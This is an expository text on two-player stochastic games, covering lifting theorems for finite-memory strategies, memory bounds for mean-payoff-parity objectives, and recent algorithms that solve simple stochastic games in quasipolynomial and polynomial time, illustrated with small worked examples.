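Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues (2021), in *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games*, describe larger gaps. Suppose Max wants to maximise the probability that the discounted sum is at least 0, rather than the sum's expected value. Positional strategies are enough without chance, but no fixed amount of memory is enough for all arenas with chance.

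### Lifting strategies with memory

In weak parity games, a player can still play optimally by remembering only the largest priority so far. With priorities from 0 to k, this takes at most k + 1 memory states, however large the arena is. Bouyer and colleagues extend the lifting theorem to this kind of memory. It starts in a fixed state and its updates depend only on the labels, so the same memory works in every arena.

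Suppose that pure strategies with memory M₁ are optimal for Max in every finite one-player game that Max controls, and that pure strategies with memory M₂ are optimal for Min in every finite one-player game that Min controls. Then in every finite two-player stochastic game, both players have optimal pure strategies that run M₁ and M₂ side by side. If M₁ has three states and M₂ has four, the combined memory has twelve. The original theorem is the case where each memory has one state.

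The proof pairs vertices with memory states, as in the earlier construction for opponents with memory, so that a strategy with memory becomes positional on a larger arena. The induction deletes edges from this arena, and it is hard to show directly that the result still has the paired form. Bouyer and colleagues therefore use an equivalent property that is easier to check. An arena has this property if we can assign a memory state to each vertex so that start vertices get the memory's starting state and every edge changes the state as its label requires. Deleting edges preserves this property.

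The resulting strategies can also be subgame perfect, meaning they stay optimal after every history, even one that includes mistakes. Without this property, a strategy might guarantee the value but fail to fully exploit an opponent's error.

All ω-regular objectives have suitable memories. For example, a player who wants to visit two sets infinitely often only needs to remember which set to visit next. According to *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), ω-regular objectives are the only ones for which this kind of memory is enough on all infinite arenas without chance.

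The lifting theorem fails if the memory may depend on the arena. *One-to-Two-Player Lifting for Mildly Growing Memory* (2021) describes a payoff for which both players have optimal finite-memory strategies in every one-player game without chance, but not in a certain two-player game with only two vertices.

Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, give an example in which the one-player condition holds with chance as well. Min owns a vertex u, and Max owns a vertex v. The owner of the current vertex can stay or move to the other vertex. Each move from u subtracts 1 from a running total, and each move from v adds 1. Max wins in either of two cases:

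- From some point on, the token stays on u forever.
- The token visits u infinitely often, and the running total doesn't tend to −∞.

With this objective, finite memory is enough for either player in every MDP. In the two-vertex game, Max can win by staying on v until the total is back to 0, but this requires counting without limit. A pure strategy with m memory states leaves v within m moves or never leaves. If it leaves, Min can spend m + 1 moves on u each time, which drives the total to −∞. If it never leaves, the token visits u only finitely often.

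The same example rules out a lifting theorem for randomised strategies. Each player has an optimal memoryless randomised strategy in every MDP with this objective. But in the example, Min can reduce Max's probability of winning to 0 if Max uses any finite-memory strategy, even a randomised one.

### Combining mean payoff with parity

Dantam and Mayr also examine a 2023 lifting theorem by Gimbert and Kelmendi. It applies to payoffs that are shift-invariant and inverse-submixing, meaning that interleaving two sequences never gives a lower payoff than the worse of the two. If Max has an optimal finite-memory strategy in every finite MDP that Max controls, then Max also has one in every finite two-player game. The theorem has no condition on Min's one-player games and allows randomised strategies.

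The strategy it constructs can need a lot of memory. Max remembers Min's last move at each vertex and plays the best response to a Min who always repeats those moves. Suppose Min has k vertices with at most d exits each, and each of the resulting MDPs needs p bits of memory. Max then uses on the order of k log₂ d + dᵏp bits. With ten Min vertices and two exits at each, if Max needs no memory in the MDPs, the total is 10 bits, or 1,024 memory states. If each MDP needs one bit, the total is 1,034 bits.

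Dantam and Mayr prove that Max can need exponentially many memory states even when p = 0. In their example, each edge has several weights, and Max wants the long-run average of each weight to be above 0. Min makes k choices between two options, and Max has to copy them all to cancel their effects. The game has 6k vertices, but Max can't win almost surely with fewer than 2ᵏ memory states, even if Max randomises and Min can't see Max's memory.

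Some objectives need much less memory. In a mean-payoff-parity game, Max wants a long-run average strictly above 0 and also wants the largest recurring priority to be even. For example, in an MDP, Max might own a vertex of priority 1 with two options:

- Stay there and collect 1.
- Pay 10 to visit a vertex of priority 2, then return at no cost.

Always staying fails the parity condition, and always paying gives an average of −5. But if Max pays with probability 1/100 on each visit, the average is about 0.88, and the token almost surely visits priority 2 infinitely often. A pure strategy has to stay more than ten times per payment on average, so it needs a counter. If the price is 2ᵏ, the counter needs more than 2ᵏ states, although writing down the price takes only k + 1 bits.

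For winning almost surely, Dantam and Mayr give these worst-case numbers of memory states:

| Max's strategy | MDP | Two-player stochastic game |
|---|---|---|
| pure | exponential in the size of the MDP | at most doubly exponential in the size of the game |
| randomised | 1 | the number of distinct even priorities |

The bound for randomised strategies in two-player games is exact in the worst case. Dantam and Mayr show this using a game without chance. In each round, Min picks an even number j from 2 to 2n, and Max then picks an odd number i from 1 to 2n − 1. The two numbers are also the priorities that occur in that round, and Max's total changes by i − j + 2.

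Max wins by always picking j − 1, where j is the even number Min picked. If Min picks 6, for instance, Max picks 5 and gains 1. Picking 3 would lose 1, and picking 7 would make the larger priority odd. Max therefore has to remember which of the n even numbers Min chose. With fewer than n memory states, no strategy guarantees any positive probability of winning.

Max achieves the bound by using randomness to time the first of two phases. In the first phase, Max plays for a high average and occasionally heads for the largest even priority. In the second, Max plays a smaller game without that priority. Max ends the first phase with a small probability at each step, so it usually lasts long enough to make up for any losses in the second. Each even priority after the first adds at most one memory state.

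These bounds depend on the average being strictly above 0. If an average of exactly 0 is enough, Max may need infinite memory even when playing alone without chance. Suppose that in the example above, staying gives a reward of 0 and visiting priority 2 gives −1. Max can then win by visiting less and less often, for instance at moves 2, 4, 8 and 16. But with a finite-memory strategy, Max either visits at a steady positive rate, which makes the average negative, or eventually stops visiting.

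## How much harder is a game with two players to solve than one with a single player?

Linear programming finds the values of a Markov decision process in polynomial time. Researchers had no polynomial-time method for simple stochastic games, which have two players, until 2026, although Condon had shown in 1992 that the problem was unlikely to be among the hardest in its class. The new method had brought the two problems much closer in difficulty by November 2026.

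The linear programme itself doesn't extend to two players. In the six-vertex game, the natural conditions are

- x(a) ≥ x(b) and x(a) ≥ x(c);
- x(b) ≤ x(a) and x(b) ≤ x(d);
- x(c) = 1/2 + x(a)/4 and x(d) = 3/5.

The true values are 2/3 at a and 3/5 at b. Minimising the total gives b the value 0, and maximising it gives a the value 1. Minimising x(a) − x(b) happens to work here. But if we add two Min vertices whose only exits lead to a, and subtract their values too, the minimum again has x(a) = 1. The objective has to push Max's values down and Min's up, and no fixed weighting of the two gives the true values in every game.

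### A short proof for either answer

Condon's argument concerns the yes-or-no question of whether Max can guarantee a probability of at least q of reaching the target from a given vertex. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, meaning evidence that we can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one.

For simple stochastic games, the certificate is a positional strategy:

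1. If the answer is yes, the certificate is an optimal positional strategy for Max. Fixing it leaves an MDP in which Min makes all the choices.
2. We solve this MDP in polynomial time and check that its value is at least q.
3. If the answer is no, the certificate is an optimal positional strategy for Min. Fixing it leaves an MDP for Max, and we check that its value is below q.

For example, when q = 0.65, the answer from a is yes, and the certificate is Max's move to c, which guarantees at least 2/3. The answer from b is no, and the certificate is Min's move to d, which holds Max to 3/5. Finding these strategies may be hard, but checking each one only requires solving a one-player problem.

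Simple stochastic games are among the few natural problems known to have short certificates for both yes and no answers. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a tour within the given distance proves that one exists, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that none exists. If simple stochastic games were NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, then NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

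An algorithm for the yes-or-no question is enough to solve the whole game. The value is a fraction whose denominator is at most some number M with polynomially many digits. Two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/M² apart, so we can find the value by binary search with about 2 log₂ M questions. To find a strategy, we go through the players' vertices one at a time. At each vertex, we try deleting all but one exit and computing the values again, until we find an exit that leaves every value unchanged. There is always at least one, and we keep it before moving to the next vertex.

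### Chance can stand in for other payoffs

Simple stochastic games have the simplest objective in this field, but other games can be translated into them, including games without chance. In 1996 Uri Zwick and Michael Paterson translated deterministic mean-payoff games into discounted games, and discounted games into simple stochastic games. Parity games can be translated into mean-payoff games, and from there into simple stochastic games by the same steps.

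A parity game with n vertices becomes a mean-payoff game if every edge that leaves a vertex of priority p gets the weight (−n)ᵖ. When both players use positional strategies, the token ends up repeating a cycle of at most n vertices. If the largest priority on the cycle is p, one edge of that priority outweighs all the edges of lower priority together, because their weights add up to at most (n − 1)nᵖ⁻¹ in absolute value. The average weight is therefore positive exactly when p is even. With n = 3, for example, a cycle with priorities 1, 1 and 2 has weights −3, −3 and 9, which add up to 3.

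**From mean payoff to discounted payoff.** Let W be the largest absolute weight, and multiply the discounted sum by 1 − λ to make it comparable with an average. If a play enters a cycle within n moves, its discounted payoff is within 2n(1 − λ)W of its mean payoff. With whole-number weights, a positive mean payoff is at least 1/n. If λ = 1 − 1/(5n²W), the two payoffs differ by at most 2/(5n), so the mean payoff is positive exactly when the discounted value is above 1/(2n).

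The discounted payoff game becomes a reachability game in which play stops after each move with probability 1 − λ, as in the earlier construction. When play stops, the token goes to the target with probability (w + W)/2W, where w is the weight of the last edge, and to a losing sink otherwise. Max wins the original parity game exactly when the probability of reaching the target is above 1/2 + 1/(4nW).

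The numbers in this chain can be huge, but they have polynomially many digits, so the translation takes polynomial time. The gadget of Berthon and colleagues, described earlier, reduces stochastic parity games to reachability without going through mean payoff.

In 2009, Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen proved that a polynomial-time method for any one of the reachability, discounted and mean-payoff versions of turn-based stochastic games would give polynomial-time methods for the other two. The resulting method may have to solve several games of one kind to solve a single game of another. Reducing reachability to mean payoff is easy, because a reachability game becomes a mean-payoff game if the loop at the target has weight 1 and every other edge has weight 0.

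Chance seemed to add difficulty when the numbers were small. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm is fast when the numbers in the input are small but may be slow when they have many digits. Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan found one for deterministic mean-payoff games in 1988. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues state in *A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* (2016) that a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for games with chance vertices would imply a polynomial one.

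Chance vertices can replace large numbers. For instance, a row of 30 fair coins can produce an event with probability less than one in a billion, using only the probability 1/2. Every game in Andersson and Miltersen's equivalence translates into one with fair coins, whose only numbers are 0, 1/2 and 1. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm would be fast on all of these coin games.

### When there are few chance vertices

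If chance makes these games hard, a game with few chance vertices should be easier. Hugo Gimbert and Florian Horn showed in 2009 that knowing how a reachability game's chance vertices rank by value is enough to solve it.

Suppose we guess that ranking. Until the token reaches a chance vertex, the players are playing a game without chance, in which Max wants to reach a highly ranked chance vertex and Min wants to reach a low one. Working backwards from the top of the ranking gives a positional strategy for each player. Fixing both strategies turns the game into a Markov chain, whose probabilities either match the guessed ranking or show that it is wrong.

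In the six-vertex example, there are two rankings to try:

- If c ranks above d, Max moves from a to c and Min moves from b to d. The chain gives c the value 2/3 and d the value 3/5, as guessed.
- If d ranks above c, Max would like to reach d, but Min can return the token from b. Max therefore moves from a to c, and Min moves from b to a. The chain still gives c the value 2/3, so the guess was wrong.

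With the changed odds from earlier, c has the value 8/15 in both chains, so only the second ranking is consistent. When the value equations have several solutions, Gimbert and Horn need another condition to exclude rankings that match a false solution.

With k chance vertices there are k! rankings, which is about 2 × 10¹⁸ for k = 20. In 2012 Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen gave a method for fair coins that avoids trying them all. It alternates between solving the game without chance, using the current estimates at the coins, and updating those estimates as in value iteration. It takes on the order of k2ᵏ(k log k + n) steps, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ for 20 coins and 1,000 vertices, ignoring a constant factor. In 2019 David Auger, Pierre Coucheney and Yann Strozecki gave a randomised algorithm for arbitrary rational probabilities, with an expected time of 2^O(k) times a polynomial in the input size.

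For mean payoff, the earlier algorithms for a fixed number of chance vertices were pseudo-polynomial, so they slowed down as the weights grew. Lu and colleagues removed this dependence in November 2026 with an algorithm that takes N^O(2ᵏ) operations, where k is the number of chance vertices and N is 2 plus the number of vertices and edges. For each fixed k, this is polynomial in the size of the graph, whatever the weights and probabilities.

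### Replacing a chance vertex with an unknown number

The algorithm of Lu and colleagues removes one chance vertex at a time. In a game with discount factor λ, it replaces a chance vertex c with a terminal vertex worth x to Max. Each x determines the values of all the other vertices in the new game. If x is the true value of c, these are also their values in the original game, so the task is to find this x.

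The chance equation at c identifies the true value of x. Let g(x) = E(x) − x, where E(x) is Max's expected value after a draw with the original probabilities at c, computed from the values of the new game. At the true value, g(x) = 0.

There is only one such number. Suppose we raise x by δ while both players keep their strategies. The payoff from any vertex rises by δ times the discounted chance of reaching c, an amount between 0 and δ. The same bounds hold when both players adjust optimally. After discounting, the expected result of the draw at c therefore rises by at most λδ, while x rises by δ. So g always falls as x grows, and it crosses 0 exactly once.

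The six-vertex example works the same way even without discounting. We replace c with a terminal worth x and treat d as a terminal worth 3/5, since d leads only to t and s. From a, Max's best move is to c, which is worth x. From b, Min can hold Max to the smaller of x and 3/5. The chance equation is g(x) = 1/2 + x/4 − x = 0, so x = 2/3.

In larger games, the values at other vertices depend on x in more complicated ways. We could narrow down the crossing point by repeated halving, but this gives only an approximation, and the number of rounds would depend on the required accuracy. Lu and colleagues find the exact answer by treating the true value x* as an unknown in the solver for the smaller game:

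1. Run the solver with x* as the worth of c. Every quantity that depends on the payoffs then has the form Ax* + B, with A and B known.
2. Adding such quantities or multiplying them by known numbers causes no difficulty. When the solver has to compare two of them, it needs the sign of some Ax* + B. If A isn't 0, this depends on whether x* is above, below or equal to y = −B/A.
3. To find out, give c the worth y, solve the resulting game in the ordinary way, and compute g(y). If g(y) is positive, x* is larger than y. If it is negative, x* is smaller, and if it is 0, they are equal.
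4. Continue the run with the correct answer. The strategies it produces are optimal for the original game.

In the example, Min's choice at b depends on whether x* is larger than 3/5, which we can check without computing x*. Setting y = 3/5 gives g(y) = 1/2 + 3/20 − 3/5 = 1/20, so x* is larger and Min should move to d. With the changed odds, g(y) = 2/5 + 3/20 − 3/5 = −1/20, so x* is smaller and Min should return the token to a.

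Each comparison can require solving the smaller game once more, so removing a chance vertex roughly squares the running time. If the solver without chance takes Nʳ operations, k chance vertices raise the exponent to about 2ᵏr, apart from some extra work at each stage. For mean payoff, the algorithm first computes a discount factor close enough to 1 to preserve optimality, as described for MDPs.

The starting point is a solver for deterministic discounted games. It keeps one strategy for each player. Fixing either strategy leaves an MDP for the other player, and the solver solves both MDPs. One gives a lower bound L on the value at each vertex, and the other gives an upper bound U. Each round changes the strategies so that the largest gap between U and L shrinks by at least half.

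Repeated halving could go on forever if arbitrarily small gaps were possible. But in a deterministic game, every play between two positional strategies enters a cycle within n moves. The possible gaps are therefore combinations, with small whole-number coefficients, of a fixed list of polynomially many numbers. Lu and colleagues show that all nonzero combinations lie in polynomially many ranges and that halving passes through each range in polynomially many rounds, so the gap must be 0 after polynomially many rounds in total.

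This solver uses a number of operations polynomial in the size of the graph, even when λ is extremely close to 1. Deterministic mean-payoff games can therefore be solved in polynomial time, and so can parity games, which reduce to mean-payoff games with weights (−n)ᵖ.

### Methods that improve one player's strategy

With many chance vertices, the bounds above are too large to be useful. One older approach extends policy iteration to two players. Max keeps a positional strategy, Min replies with a best response, and Max then switches to better successors. In the six-vertex game, suppose Max starts by moving from a to b. Min returns the token to a, so Max has no chance of winning from a and switches to c, where the chance is 1/2. Min's best response at b is now to move to d, and Max cannot improve further.

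Thomas Dueholm Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for two-player turn-based stochastic games when the discount factor is fixed. The exponential examples for MDPs apply to two-player games too, since an MDP is a game in which one player has no choices.

Walter Ludwig found a faster method in 1995 by using randomness to choose which part of Max's strategy to improve. Suppose each of Max's n vertices has two exits:

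1. Pick one of these vertices at random, and keep Max's current choice there.
2. Solve the rest of the game recursively, which leaves n − 1 free choices.
3. If switching at the chosen vertex improves the result, make the switch and solve again from the new strategy. Otherwise stop.

Because the algorithm picks the vertex at random, the second recursion takes less work than it appears to. Each Max vertex v has a best strategy among those that keep the original choice at v, and the vertices can be ranked by how good these strategies are. Once the algorithm switches at the chosen vertex, its strategy is better than any that keeps the original choice at that vertex or at any vertex ranked below it, so it never goes back to those choices. On average, this settles about half of the choices.

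If T(n) is the expected number of switches, this gives the bound

T(n) ≤ T(n − 1) + (1 + T(0) + 1 + T(1) + … + 1 + T(n − 1))/n,

which grows roughly like e^(2√n). For n = 100 that is about half a billion, compared with about 10³⁰ positional strategies. Such a bound is subexponential, since the exponent grows more slowly than n. More recently, Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, gave a sharper bound for a randomised method that allows any number of actions at each vertex.

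### Solving the value equations directly

Other algorithms from 2026 treat the whole game as a fixed-point problem. Applying the right-hand sides of the value equations to a list of estimates gives a new list, and the true values are a list that this operation leaves unchanged. The operation is nonexpansive, meaning it never increases the largest difference between two lists. As shown earlier, if the game stops with probability γ at every move, the operation is a contraction with factor 1 − γ.

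Value iteration repeats the operation, which can take on the order of 1/γ rounds. The construction of Bertrand and colleagues requires γ = 1/160,000 for the six-vertex arena. At that value, the general error bound guarantees an accuracy of one millionth after about 2.2 million rounds. 1/γ grows exponentially with the number of chance vertices.

A faster search has to use the direction in which each estimate moves. At the vertex where the current estimate is furthest from the true value, say by u, one application of the operation brings the estimate within (1 − γ)u of the true value, so it must move in the right direction. Estimates at other vertices may move in the wrong direction because of bad estimates at neighbouring vertices. The difficulty is identifying which estimates moved in the right direction.

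Feodorov and Haslebacher obtained a subexponential fixed-point algorithm in 2026. According to *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), this led to the first deterministic subexponential algorithm for simple stochastic games. It runs in S^O(√n) time, where S is the input size and n is the number of vertices.

The next improvement was to quasipolynomial time, in which the exponent is a power of the logarithm of the input size. Parity games had such an algorithm from 2017, but its methods did not carry over to mean-payoff games. OpenAI's manuscript of 5 October 2026 gave one for turn-based stochastic mean-payoff games. For an input of L bits, the algorithm finds all vertices with a value of at least 0 in 2^O((log L)²) steps. Running it after subtracting q from every weight tests whether a value is at least q, so repeated tests give the value. According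 to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal model produced the results in this release, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

Soleymani and Farina independently found a quasipolynomial-time algorithm in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026). Their algorithm keeps a cube, with one dimension for each vertex, that contains the list of true values. In every round, it moves one of the two opposite faces in each dimension inwards by an eighth of the cube's width.

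Moving a face is safe as long as the algorithm picks the correct one whenever the true value lies within an eighth of the width from either face. If the true value is further inside, either face can move. To choose the face, the algorithm splits the dimensions into two halves and solves a smaller fixed-point problem for each. The results are reliable only for values extremely close to a face, so the algorithm combines many of them by a weighted vote.

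For values with polynomially many digits, the bound is 2^O((log n)³), a little larger than OpenAI's. The OpenAI algorithms also use the fact that raising an estimate at one vertex never lowers the result at another. Soleymani and Farina require only that the operation be nonexpansive, so their method also applies outside games. They point out that a polynomial-time method for finding fixed points of nonexpansive operations would also solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time.

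### Polynomial time for two players

That method appeared the following month. OpenAI's linear-programming manuscript of 24 November contains a search procedure that Lu and colleagues adapt to fixed points. The procedure treats the unknown values as prices in an imaginary market. Each trader represents a guess about a few of the values, and the algorithm proposes the prices at which the market balances.

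Traders whose guesses fit the observed directions gain wealth, and the others lose it. The correct traders gain whenever a proposal is badly wrong, and since total wealth never grows, this can happen only a limited number of times. There are exponentially many traders, but the algorithm groups those whose trades have been alike, so it never has to list them all.

Lu and colleagues prove that the procedure finds an approximate fixed point of any nonexpansive operation in time polynomial in the number of unknowns and the number of bits of accuracy. They use it inside their deterministic solver, but it also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games with any number of chance vertices:

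1. Turn the game into a stopping game by adding a small probability γ of losing at every move, as Bertrand and colleagues do. Writing down γ takes only polynomially many bits.
2. Find estimates that change by at most 2⁻ʳ when we apply the value equations. Each is then within 2⁻ʳ/γ of the true value.
3. Choose r large enough to leave only one possible fraction within that distance, and round to it. Polynomially many bits are enough, because the denominators have polynomially many digits.
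4. At each player's vertex, take an edge that attains the maximum or minimum. These edges form optimal positional strategies in the stopping game, and therefore in the original.

The small stopping probability no longer makes the running time too long, because the running time depends on the number of bits in 1/γ rather than on 1/γ itself. In the six-vertex example, r = 38 guarantees an accuracy of one millionth.

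Kalai's list of results from November 2026 also includes a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an optimal strategy in a stochastic zero-sum game with perfect information. Andersson and Miltersen's equivalence extends a polynomial-time solution for reachability to discounted and mean-payoff games, and the translation by Berthon and colleagues extends it to stochastic parity games.

The fixed-point algorithm is only weakly polynomial, unlike the new linear-programming algorithm for MDPs. The N^O(2ᵏ) algorithm for two players is strongly polynomial only when the number k of chance vertices is fixed.

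The fixed-point method also covers Shapley's discounted games, in which both players choose at the same time. To evaluate the value equations for these games, the algorithm uses linear programming to solve a small simultaneous game at each position. The values can be irrational, so the algorithm approximates them to any chosen number of digits.
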